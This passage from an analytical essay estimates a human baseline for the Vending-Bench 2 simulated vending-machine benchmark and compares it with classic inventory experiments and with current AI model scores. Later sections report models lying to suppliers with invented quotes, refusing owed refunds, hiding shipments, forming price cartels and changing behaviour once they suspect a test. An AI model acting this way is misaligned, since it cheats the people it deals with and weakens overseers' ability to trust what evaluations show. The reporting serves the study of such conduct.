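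A player who knows the form of the simulation's equations still has to discover the numbers for each product, and the equations don't cover what suppliers will accept. Fable 5.2 recalled from the published paper which three figures the simulation stores for each product, but it finished the year in twelfth place, with $9,628.

The only human evidence is a single run on the first version, which lasted about as long as this learning period. The player never spotted the weekday pattern and gained only about $5 a day, a fortieth of the $206. That result is weak evidence against the assumption, because a good player would spend far more than five hours on the data. But it suggests that a player doesn't learn much just from seeing 60 days of sales.

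### How far the total moves

The table below recalculates the total for different discounts and learning periods. It scales the $206 in proportion to the profits in the invented example, where $206 corresponds to a unit cost of $2. Like Andon Labs' estimate, it counts nothing for the learning period. It leaves out the starting $500.

| Discount from suppliers | 30 days of learning | 60 days | 120 days |
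|---|---|---|---|
| None | $38,500 | $35,000 | $28,000 |
| 25% | $52,400 | $47,600 | $38,200 |
| 50% | $68,400 | $62,200 | $49,900 |
| Free goods | $106,900 | $97,200 | $77,900 |

The estimate falls by about $15,000 if the player gets 25% off instead of 50%, and by about $12,000 if the player needs 120 days instead of 60. If both happen, it falls to about $38,000, or 61% of the original.

These results do not depend heavily on the invented elasticity. With 60 days of learning and a 25% discount, any elasticity between 1 and 3 gives a total between $43,000 and $50,000. The shape of the demand curve matters more. On AutoVend's curve, with elasticities of 2.4 to 3.5, the same player would make $23,000 to $35,000.

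Andon Labs' estimate is conservative in one respect. A real player would sell things while learning, so the learning period would reduce earnings less than the table shows. A player who needed 120 days to learn but earned half of the final $206 a day during that time would finish with $62,212, exactly the published sum.

The estimate makes less allowance for late deliveries, refunds and other later problems. It assumes the player earns $206 on each of the 302 days, unless Andon Labs had already allowed for bad days in that average. Each week with an empty machine would reduce the total by $1,442.

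The choice of product affects the total as much as the discount does. If the player chose a snack with the same base sales and elasticity but half the reference price and half the cost, every profit in the example would halve, and the total for a 50% discount and 60 days of learning would drop to about $31,000.

The estimate depends heavily on all its assumptions holding at once. If the less favourable cases are combined, a player with the cheaper snack, no discount and 120 days of learning would make about $14,000 and end the year with $14,500. That is slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's $15,515, even though this player keeps the machine running all year and prices the snack perfectly once they have learned how. Gemini 4 Carbon had raised the top score to $16,484 by November 2026.

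### Which player the figure describes

Nobody has reported a person reaching $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2. The figure is for someone who finds a product as good as the models' best, gets very good terms from suppliers, and analyses the sales data well within two months. If a capable person had an independent 60% chance of managing each of these, only 22% would manage all three. The true share could be higher, because someone who is careful with data is probably careful with suppliers too.

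A typical human would probably earn less, since many people accept the first reasonable quote and few would run deliberate price tests. How much less is unknown. The assumptions describe what a skilled person could do, not how common such skill is.

A human player who talked suppliers into free goods or found a much more valuable product would easily make more than the estimated $63,000.

The weakest assumption, about negotiation, would also be the easiest to check, because nobody would have to play a full year. Andon Labs could give 20 people an hour each to bargain by email with the simulated suppliers over the price of Doritos, and record the best price each person got. If the median discount was close to 50%, the estimate would apply to many more people than it seems to now. If it was closer to 25%, a good player's total would be nearer $48,000, even with everything else unchanged.

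## The best possible score and why people fall short of it

The $63,000 estimate assumes that a good player could find the best set-up for the machine from 60 days of sales. That assumption is more plausible if people usually come close to the best possible play. We can't check this in Vending-Bench 2, because nobody has calculated its best score. But some simpler management games have a known best score, or a good approximation of one, and researchers have compared people's results with it since the 1980s. In one of these games, people missed out on about 5% of the profit they could have made. In another, their costs were ten times as high as necessary.

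### Three meanings of "optimum"

The informed optimum is the highest average score a player could achieve if they knew the demand equations from the first day, including the figures for every product. This player still couldn't foresee random noise, but would never waste a week on a product that won't sell.

The learning optimum is the highest average score of a player who has to discover those figures by trading. It is lower than the informed optimum even if the player makes no mistakes, because every test takes time. Suppose a shop has room for one product and can choose from 50. Each product's daily profit is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $20, and one week of sales reveals it exactly. An informed player sells the best of the 50 all year and makes about $7,140. A player who has to learn might try several products for a week each and then keep the best one. The best number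 to try is nine, which makes about $6,050 on average, or 15% less. Trying all 50 would make only about $3,775, because just two weeks would be left to sell the best one. If we compared a person with the informed optimum, we would blame them for that 15%, although no amount of skill could recover all of it.

The exploit ceiling is the highest score a player can reach by using flaws in the simulation. For example, a demand formula may give absurd results at extreme prices, or a simulated supplier may agree to terms that no real supplier would accept.

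### Why Vending-Bench 2 has no useful maximum

Andon Labs describes a perfect strategy for Vending-Bench 2, in which the player finds suppliers of extremely valuable goods, negotiates the purchase price down to zero, and always keeps the machine in the set-up that does best under the sales equations. The company designed the test to have no maximum score, and says that a superintelligent AI could in theory make almost unlimited money.

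The sales equations show why. If the goods are free and the player charges the best price, the formula from the previous section gives a daily profit for each product of

*B* × *r* × (1 + *e*)²/(4*e*)

where *B* is base sales per day, *r* the reference price and *e* the elasticity. Profit rises in proportion to the reference price. The invented $6 snack would earn $50 a day. An item with the same elasticity, a reference price of $500 and base sales of one a day would earn $521 a day, or about $190,000 a year. At a reference price of $5,000 it would earn ten times as much again.

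If a language model still makes up these figures, as Backlund and Petersson describe for the first version, the best possible score depends on what it would invent for goods that no vending machine has ever sold. Whether those guesses are cautious or careless has nothing to do with running a business well.

The equations also give unrealistic results when the elasticity is very low. With an elasticity of 0.1, the best price for a product that costs the seller nothing is 5.5 times the reference price, and sales are still 55% of normal. The formula assumes that demand falls in a straight line however high the price goes. Real customers may hardly notice a 10% increase, but most would not buy a can of cola at five times the usual price.

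A persistent player may also be able to persuade the simulated suppliers to give goods away. Large profits made this way would mainly show that one language model could convince another, and they would disappear if Andon Labs set minimum prices for the suppliers' goods.

The line between good business and exploiting a flaw is hard to draw. A buyer who gets 30% off has negotiated well, and one who gets everything free has probably found a flaw, but many discounts fall in between. A dollar saved adds the same amount to the money balance whether it came from negotiating or from a flaw.

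An almost infinite maximum score is useless for measuring how far agents fall short, because Grok 4.3's $35 and Gemini 4 Carbon's $16,484 would both be close to 0% of it. Andon Labs says that a perfect strategy would be extremely hard to carry out even for the smartest people. To find out how close people come to the best possible score, we need tasks where that score can be calculated.

### Ordering stock once

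In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing demand and can't order more later. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, had 34 MBA students at Duke University make this decision 30 times for an imaginary product. It sold for 12 francs (a currency invented for the experiment), and unsold units were worthless. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300, and the students knew this. Each unit cost them 3 francs in half of the decisions and 9 francs in the other half.

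At a cost of 3 francs, one more unit earns 9 francs if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't. It is therefore worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above 25%, which is true up to the 225th unit. At a cost of 9 francs, the chance has to be above 75%, so the best order is 75 units.

The students ordered too little of the cheap product and too much of the expensive one. Schweitzer and Cachon then ran a second experiment with students who had already studied the newsvendor problem in class. Those who faced the same range of demand did much the same. The percentages below are the expected profit a seller would lose by always ordering the average amount.

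| | Unit cost 3 | Unit cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| Average order, first experiment | 177 | 134 |
| Profit lost | 5% | 62% |
| Average order, trained students | 187 | 142 |
| Profit lost | 3% | 80% |

We can check the 5% with a short calculation. If the seller orders *q* units at a cost of 3 francs, expected profit is

12 × (*q* − *q*²/600) − 3*q* = 9*q* − *q*²/50

The best order, 225, gives about 1,012 francs, and the average order, 176.68, gives about 966, which is 4.6% less. Schweitzer and Cachon report 675 and 644 francs. Their figures seem to be wrong, since both are two-thirds of what their stated prices imply, but the percentage difference is right.

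The loss is small because profit changes little near its peak. An order *x* units away from the best one loses *x*²/50 francs, so an error of 10 units loses 2 francs and an error of 100 loses 200. The students' orders were off by 21% of the best order, but they lost only 5% of the profit.

This calculation slightly understates the students' loss because it treats everyone as ordering the average amount. The loss grows faster than the size of the error, so differences between people add to the average loss. The test statistics that Schweitzer and Cachon report imply that individual students' average orders had a standard deviation of about 42 units. Including that spread raises the loss to about 8%. It would be higher still if we could include the changes each student made from round to round.

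The percentage shortfall looks much worse for the expensive product mostly because there was so little profit to earn from it. The best possible profit was only about 112 francs, compared with 1,012 for the cheap product. The average error was 59 units for the expensive product and 48 for the cheap one, and these errors cost 70 and 47 francs respectively. A percentage shortfall therefore depends on how much profit was available as well as on how badly people chose.

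The students' orders are what we would expect from people who start at average demand, about 150, and don't move far enough towards the best order. They would also fit people who dislike being left with a mismatch between stock and demand, whatever it costs. Caution doesn't explain the errors, because a cautious seller would order too little of both products, and these students ordered too much of the expensive one.

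*Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) describes how two university teams repeated the experiment. The University of Texas at Dallas' page on the project lists the result as a full replication.

Language models do better on this task. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), their orders stayed close to the best quantity, while people's orders varied a lot from round to round and often missed it.

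### The beer game

In the beer game, four people run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory manager. Customers order beer from the retailer, who ships it from stock and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler buys from the distributor, who buys from the factory. Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to come down, so each player waits at least three weeks for a delivery, or longer if the supplier has run out.

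Every case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and every case that a player owes a customer costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989) analysed 11 of these games, played by 44 students and business executives. The average team's costs were $2,028, compared with a benchmark of $204.

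The benchmark is not the true optimum, which Sterman considered too complex to calculate. It comes from a simple ordering rule:

order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × cases already on order)

Here *α* is the share of the shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and *β* is the share of the cases already on order that the player takes into account. Orders can't fall below zero. Sterman simulated the game with many settings and took the lowest cost. A better rule might lead to a lower cost, so the players' costs could be more than ten times the true optimum.

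The sample also makes the players look better than they were. Sterman started with 48 games and dropped those with serious bookkeeping errors, which were slightly more common in the games that went worst. But the simulated rule had a big advantage, because Sterman tuned its settings on the same pattern of demand that it then faced. The players had no such preparation, so some of the tenfold gap comes from their having to learn as they played.

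Most of the shortfall seems to come from players undercounting what they have already ordered. In the best version of the rule, *α* and *β* are both 1, so the player makes up the whole shortage at once but counts everything already on order. When Sterman fitted the rule to each person's decisions, the average *β* was 0.34. Five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of their outstanding orders into account.

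One factory manager completely ignored orders that hadn't arrived yet and ordered 65% of any shortage every week. Suppose such a player is 20 cases short. They order 13 cases a week for three weeks because nothing has arrived yet, so 39 cases are on the way to cover a shortage of 20. In the actual game, this manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock that the distributor didn't want.

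Each player's excess orders give the next player misleading information. Weekly customer orders rose by four cases, but weekly factory orders rose by an average of 28 at their peak, seven times as much. Supply chain researchers call this growing swing in orders the bullwhip effect.

Players also had trouble learning from the game. Afterwards, Sterman asked them to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, although customer orders had stayed at eight since week 5. A player who blames customers will try to forecast demand better next time, which won't help much if the problem is forgetting what is already on order.

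We can't directly compare costs ten times too high with a profit 5% too low, because costs can multiply many times over while profit falls by a modest share. Suppose the chain earned $20 on each of the 272 cases that customers ordered in 36 weeks, before the costs of stock and late deliveries. Profit would then be $5,236 at the benchmark and $3,412 for the average team, a shortfall of 35%. That is still far more than 5%, and the structure of the games explains much of the difference. A newsvendor's mistake affects only one round, but an excessive order in the beer game arrives as unwanted stock three weeks later, after the other players have already reacted to it.

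### Language models in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with agents running on the same language model. They compared the agents with teams from Georgia Tech classes, in which more than 100 students had played under the same conditions. In the best set-up, the agents' costs were 80% below the student teams' average.

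The results behind that average varied widely. Of the 11 teams in the 20-week comparison, five spent less than $1,100 and four spent more than $4,700. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, whose costs of $208,920 would have raised the human average from $3,207 to more than $20,000. The last column of the table shows how many student teams did better than each score.

| Player | Cost over 20 weeks | Student teams with lower costs (of 11) |
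|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 9 |
| *Student teams, mean* | $3,207 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | 7 |
| *Student teams, median* | $1,735 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini with help | $1,596 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with help | $1,063 | 4 |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | 1 |
| *Best student team* | $696 | 0 |
| Small Qwen model with help | $652 | 0 |

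"With help" means that the agents, unlike the students, learned what customers had ordered that week and couldn't spend more than a fixed budget. The small Qwen model appears as Qwen-3 4B in the study's text and as Qwen2.5 3B in its cost table.

GPT-5 mini beat the teams' mean cost by a third, but its cost was 23% higher than their median. Long and colleagues say it exceeded human-level performance, which is true only if the mean is used as the human level. The same thing happened in the longer games. Over 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, while the median for the six student teams the researchers kept was $3,528.

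The small Qwen model's result is more convincing, since only one team did better. The model is tiny by current standards, so success in the game probably depends more on steady ordering than on general ability. All of these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which could do much better.

Even the best set-up was probably far from the optimum. Sterman's benchmark, a simple rule, had costs of $204 over about 36 weeks, while the best agents had costs of $652 over only 20. The two versions of the game use the same cost rates and pattern of demand, but they may differ in other details, such as starting stock. If they are similar enough to compare, the agents could beat every student team and still spend three times as much as the benchmark.

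Agents seem to make some of the same mistakes as people. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that language models also fail to count everything on order. Newer models may be improving. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by the researchers about the Georgia Tech comparison, says that newer models often used a textbook method, ordering enough to bring the total of stock and outstanding orders up to a target. This is Sterman's rule with both settings at 1.

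The agents' results also varied a lot between identical games. In 30 games of 25 weeks each, GPT-5 mini's worst cost was $8,644, more than twice its average. Long and colleagues had the small Qwen model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but its orders remained just as erratic. If the variation had been random noise around a good decision, voting should have reduced it. They concluded that the model lacked a stable way of deciding how much to order.

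Training the small Qwen model on simulated games with randomly varying demand worked much better. In the standard game, the model's average cost over 25 weeks fell from $1,585 to $952, and its worst result from $2,847 to $1,353. A spending limit without any training cut the average by about 22%.

### Could a good player figure it out?

The newsvendor students had a much easier job than someone running the Vending-Bench machine. They knew the exact range of demand, could look up the possible profits for any order before placing it, and saw the result straight away. Andon Labs' good player has to work out demand from noisy sales, for many products at once. Yet the students' average order didn't move towards the best one over 15 decisions at each cost, and studying the problem in class didn't clearly improve their orders either.

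Still, missing the best set-up doesn't always reduce profit by much. A moderate pricing error in Vending-Bench loses less than a tenth of the profit, and moderate errors in newsvendor orders also have a small effect.

Ordering should also be less risky than in the beer game, because there is only one buyer and running out of stock means lost sales but no penalty. Deliveries still take days, though, and a player who forgets what is already on order could spend most of the first $500 on stock that won't sell for weeks.

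Choosing products is where a player could lose the most, because someone who never tries the best product won't notice anything wrong.

*Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, describes a newer study by Deck, "Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions". This suggests that people can learn through practice to stop ordering too close to average demand, although the 15 rounds in Schweitzer and Cachon's experiments weren't enough. A Vending-Bench player gets a whole year to practice but can't start over after early mistakes.

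Calculation probably helps more. Schweitzer and Cachon suggest that managers forecast demand and let a formula turn the forecast into an order. Sterman's results support this. When he replaced each player with a rule fitted to that player's own decisions, costs fell by only about 5%, because the rule was more consistent but kept the player's habits. The same rule with the best settings cut costs by 90%, so the player also has to know what to calculate.

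A good player with a spreadsheet and some knowledge of stock control might therefore get close to the best prices and quantities within 60 days. Someone relying on judgement probably wouldn't, even with years of experience. Schweitzer and Cachon cite a study by Fisher and Raman (1996) of a fashion company, where an ordering algorithm raised profits by about 60% compared with the managers' decisions. A vending machine owner who fell short by as much would make about $129 a day instead of the $206 Andon Labs estimates, and would end the year with roughly $39,000.

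## What current models earn and where they lose money

Even $39,000 is more than twice what any model has earned. As of mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best average on Vending-Bench 2, at $16,484. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro led with a third of that.

### The record so far

The table shows how the top score has risen. The first figure comes from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the last from 新智元, and the others from Andon Labs.

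| Model | Reported by | Average money balance | ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 | – |

Each average comes from five or six runs, so small differences between models mean little. The ± could be the standard deviation of the runs or the standard error of their average. Even if it is the standard deviation, which would make the averages more precise, Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is less than a quarter of the lead's standard error. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) correctly called the Opus 5 score a record, but another set of runs could easily reverse the order.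 Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is four standard errors if the ± is the standard deviation and just under two if it is the standard error, so Astra very probably performs better. Gemini 4 Carbon's $970 lead over Astra could well be luck.

Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in September, $1,947 less than Opus 5, though Opus 5's runs varied so much that chance could explain the drop. Chance is unlikely to explain the low result of Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached $9,628.

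Anthropic sells its Fable models for harder work than its Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays the company's advice to use Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects in coding, finance and the sciences, but finds it not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most other purposes. Ordering soda and filling slots are easy, so extra ability on hard problems may add little to a model's balance.

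Andon Labs estimates the fees for running one simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for Astra. GPT-6 Sol's average score was $14,428, which is 93% of Astra's, for about an eighth of the fees. The fees are not deducted from the scores. Deducting them would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. Andon Labs calculates the fees without the discount that providers give for repeated text, so the actual fees may be lower.

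A person would need roughly 27 hours to complete a full year, which would come to $680 in wages at $25 an hour. A run by GPT-6 Sol costs less than a sixth of that, and a run by Astra costs somewhat more.

### From $41 a day to $206

Astra made about $41 a day, while Andon Labs estimates that a good player makes $206 a day after the learning period. Astra would need about five times its daily profit to match that, and cheaper goods would close only part of the gap.

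Halving the $4 cost of the hypothetical snack raised its profit by 78%. The same gain would raise Astra's profit from $41 to $73 a day, and better products and a better-run machine would then have to multiply that by 2.8. If Astra already pays a quarter less than the usual price, getting down to half the usual price would add only 31%, and the other improvements would have to multiply profit by 3.8.

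Under the sales equations, halving the cost multiplies profit by five only for a seller who keeps about 17 cents of every dollar customers pay. This is true for any elasticity, as long as the seller charges the most profitable price before and after. A seller who buys cans at $1.20 and sells them at $2 keeps 40 cents of every dollar. Unless Astra's margins are very thin, it must also be losing money through what it sells or how it runs the machine.

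Models do overpay, however. On day 200 of one year-long run that Andon Labs describes, Opus 5.5 estimated in its reasoning that the prices it had agreed with its distributor were about 1.2 times a benchmark price for each product. It was paying roughly $1.20 for a can of Coca-Cola and was still looking for a better deal. In a different run, Opus had an offer of soda at $1.00 on day 6, so it paid about a fifth more in the first run than it needed to pay in the second.

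Andon Labs says that good sourcing is one of two traits the top models share, and that some source well by negotiating persistently and others by finding better suppliers. A model that bargains timidly can compensate by contacting more wholesalers.

Poor product choice probably loses more money than poor pricing. In the email it sent on day 200, Opus listed prices for at least 13 products. Those that Andon Labs quotes are standard vending machine items such as soda, water, iced tea, energy drinks, Pringles and chocolate bars. The most expensive of these was a can of Monster, which cost Opus a little over $3. The sales equations make profit proportional to a product's reference price, so a machine full of low-priced items can't earn very much. At a hypothetical margin of $1.50 per item, a player needs about 29 sales a day to clear $41 after the daily fee, and about 139 to clear $206.

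An agent that follows its instructions to stock popular products may never try unusual ones. Testing unusual products also costs money in the weeks when the agent has the least to spend.

Thirteen products could also be too many, given the penalty for excessive variety. The list doesn't show how many were on sale at once, so the penalty may never have applied to this run. But an agent that spreads its money over many products buys less of each, which weakens its case for a discount.

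Retail pricing is probably a smaller problem, since moderate errors cost little and two weeks of tests are enough to correct them. Direct evidence is limited because Andon Labs mostly quotes transcripts to document misconduct towards suppliers, customers and rivals, and pricing errors rarely illustrate that.

When Andon Labs released version 2 in November 2025, it said that models did not yet show the analytical skill needed for a high score. Current models can easily do the arithmetic. On day 200, for example, Opus calculated a benchmark for every product on its list and set a target 5% below each one. The weakness seems to be in the data they use. Andon Labs says models misremember prices all the time, and an agent that misremembers a product's cost will set the wrong retail price even if its calculations are correct.

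There is no mention in the $63,000 estimate of the $100 that agents pay per million output tokens. Andon Labs says a model averages 60 to 100 million output tokens per run. Fees would therefore be $6,000 to $10,000 a year, which would explain a good part of the gap.

The token count seems too high for output alone and probably includes text that the model reads. It implies at least 10,000 tokens per message, so an agent that can see 69,000 tokens of its history would see at most its last seven messages. Hidden reasoning that drops out of the history could explain the difference, but providers charge for reasoning too. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, 60 million tokens would cost $2,400, three times the whole bill for an Astra run. If an average message has 500 tokens, the simulated fee is only $150 to $300 a year.

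### Steadiness over the year

In the first version of the test, the main danger was that a run would collapse. Backlund and Petersson found that every model had runs that collapsed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. They found no clear link between these failures and when the model's visible history filled up, so a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

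The strongest models no longer seem to collapse. We can use the published spread to work out how bad a model's worst run could have been, because with *n* runs, no single run can lie more than *n* − 1 standard errors from the average. If the ± is a standard error and Astra had six runs, the assumptions that leave the most room for a bad run, its worst run still ended with at least $10,100. The same calculation for Opus 5 gives a minimum of only about $700, so one of its runs may have gone very wrong. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, so it must have failed in most of its runs.

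Andon Labs reports that good sourcing and a constant rate of tool use throughout the year were the two traits the top models shared.

A model can perform consistently without earning much. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest spread of the ten best models in September, at ±$373, and none of its runs can have ended below about $5,400. But its average of $7,343 was less than half of Astra's.

Models still have milder memory lapses. In addition to the misremembered prices, 新智元 reports that Andon Labs said Fable 5.2 remembered poorly. An agent that forgets a price can ask the supplier again, so the lapse costs a few dollars, whereas a meltdown used to ruin the rest of the year. But lapses repeated every week reduce the profit margin.

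### A model that recognised the test

Fable 5.2 recognised that it was being tested, which is usually called evaluation awareness, and its reasoning came back to this throughout the year. According to 新智元's summary of a post by Andon Labs, the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question, and suspected that the parties it traded with were not real.

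If suspicion also led the model to place small orders and pay 40% extra for goods, its score partly measures its guesses about its examiner. The effect on profit could be large, since removing a 40% mark-up on the invented snack raises profit by about 42%. A similar gain would have taken Fable 5.2 from $9,628 to about $13,400, two thirds of the way to Astra.

But awareness probably doesn't explain the result. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor score to unwillingness to take risks. 新智元 also points out that the model had guessed partly right, because Andon Labs announces such bankruptcies and complaints in its public description of the test. A careful human player who had read that description would be wary too.

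Other models' scores also count against the explanation. Anthropic measures how often its models treat a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released together with Fable 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Yet Fable 5.2 earned slightly more than Opus 5.5 and 78% more than Fable 5.1. The comparison is loose, because the audits did not involve vending machines and the Mythos models are not identical to the Fable ones, but it shows that a model can become more aware of tests and also earn more.

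cheema objects that Anthropic publishes how common this awareness is, but next to nothing about how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. The same objection applies to Andon Labs' reading of Fable 5.2. The transcripts show suspicion and timid buying side by side. To find out whether one caused the other, Andon Labs could run the model in a disguised version of the simulation, with another kind of business and a different set of rules, and see whether its orders grew. It could also tell the model plainly that everything is simulated and that boldness can't hurt anyone.

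People who play for a human baseline know from the start that the money is imaginary, which would tend to make them bolder. The comparison therefore isn't unfair just because a model knows it too. It becomes unfair when a model believes the examiner wants something other than profit, such as caution or good manners, and pursues that instead.

Remembering the published paper could raise a model's score on Vending-Bench, but memory helps less there than on a coding test run by the security company Endor Labs, because knowing the form of the equations doesn't supply the numbers. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Endor Labs threw out 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions, which would have raised its score, because the model had recalled the original fix from its training.

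### Money made by lying

Some models raise their balance by acting dishonestly. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 all lied, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The email from day 200 is the most elaborate example. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it was paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts for months, though Opus had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. Grok 4.7 bluffed on a smaller scale. It asked a wholesaler who charged $2.55 to come down to $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that it already paid $2.45.

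Customers also lose money. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 refuses refunds and that Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. Grok also wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to take off sale.

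The count of lies may be too low. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues that models rationalize bad behaviour that their training rewarded. If a model has convinced itself that a false quote is true, its reasoning will contain no admission of the lie.

How much all this earns is uncertain, but we can estimate single items. The invented quote that cut the price Opus 5.5 paid for soda by 35 cents a can would have saved it about $1,250 if it sold ten cans a day for the rest of the year. In Andon Labs' tests, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both received hundreds of refund requests, and Opus 4.7 paid none of them while GPT-5.5 paid them all. If there were 300 requests for $3 each, refusing them saved Opus 4.7 $900, about a quarter of the $3,413 by which it beat GPT-5.5 on the leaderboard.

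Refusing refunds pays in the simulation partly because the sales equations contain no term for reputation, so customers keep buying from a machine whose owner never refunds anyone. A real owner would lose repeat customers, and perhaps the location.

Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, since Astra beat every model in the September comparison without it. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than GPT-6 Sol or Opus 5.5 but earned $3,900 less than Sol.

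Competition leads to other kinds of misconduct. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, though each still tries to maximize its own balance. Over four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, which was 12% to 27% less than each had made alone. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

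NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 formed a cartel in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by this much about one time in ten.

Opus 5's record $11,182 is its average from playing alone, but several news reports confused that test with Arena. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) says that Opus 5 made the money by lying and by breaking 11 agreements with rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also presents the sum as an Arena result. Lying to suppliers may have helped Opus 5 reach that average, but breaking cartel agreements can't have, because it had no rivals when playing alone.

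A person in the same position would also have to decide how far to go to make money. The agent's instructions include the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance", and many people would read that as permission to bluff in a game where nobody gets hurt. Others would refund the Snickers bar anyway. If half the players in a baseline study bluffed and half did not, their average result would not represent either group.

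The $63,000 estimate has the same ambiguity. It assumes half-price goods without specifying whether the good player may invent a competing quote to get them.

Researchers who run a human baseline should therefore give people and agents the same rules before they start. The simplest rules would allow hard bargaining, forbid false statements, and require players to pay refunds they owe and report deliveries they haven't paid for. Researchers could correct some existing scores without new runs by subtracting refused refunds and unpaid goods from the final balance. They can't correct for lies this way, because a false quote on day 6 changes every later order. Until someone runs a baseline with shared rules, Astra's $15,515 is a safer score to compare with an honest person's than Sol's $14,428.

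## Turning two scores into a distance and a forecast

When Vending-Bench 2 came out in November 2025, Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* described Gemini 3 Pro's "$5,000 and change" as pretty poor compared with the $63,000 from a good human strategy. Gemini 4 Carbon's score a year later closes 19% of that gap measured in dollars, or 45% measured in doublings. Gemini 3 Pro's score had to double 3.5 times to reach $63,000, while Carbon's has to double only 1.9 times. Both percentages are correct, but they lead to very different forecasts.

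### Ways to state the gap

In the table, *m* is the model's average money balance and *h* is the human baseline of $63,000.

| Measure | Formula | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | *h* − *m* | $57,522 | $47,485 | $46,516 |
| Ratio of balances | *h*/*m* | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Ratio of profits | (*h* − 500)/(*m* − 500) | 12.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
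| Normalised score, floor $0 | *m*/*h* | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.262 |
| Normalised score, floor $500 | (*m* − 500)/(*h* − 500) | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.256 |

The difference between the two scores is what an owner would lose by using the model instead of a good player. Like the scores, it depends on how many customers the designers put into the simulation. The ratio of the scores mostly cancels that out, so it is better for comparing results from different simulations.

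A normalised score rescales the result so that a chosen floor *f* counts as 0 and the human baseline as 1:

normalised score = (*m* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*)

A model that beats the baseline scores above 1, and one that does worse than the floor scores below 0. The normalised score is the model's balance divided by the human's if the floor is $0, and the model's profit divided by the human's if the floor is $500.

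None of these measures shows the model's percentile, which is the share of people it would beat. Calculating that requires the whole range of human scores, which nobody has for Vending-Bench 2. Carbon earns 26% of what the good player does, but that ratio could go with almost any percentile. Suppose the good player's $63,000 would beat 90% of people, and the logarithms of people's scores follow a bell curve. If the median person makes $33,200, Carbon beats 8% of people. If the median is $17,500, it beats 48%, and if the median is $9,200, it beats 65%.

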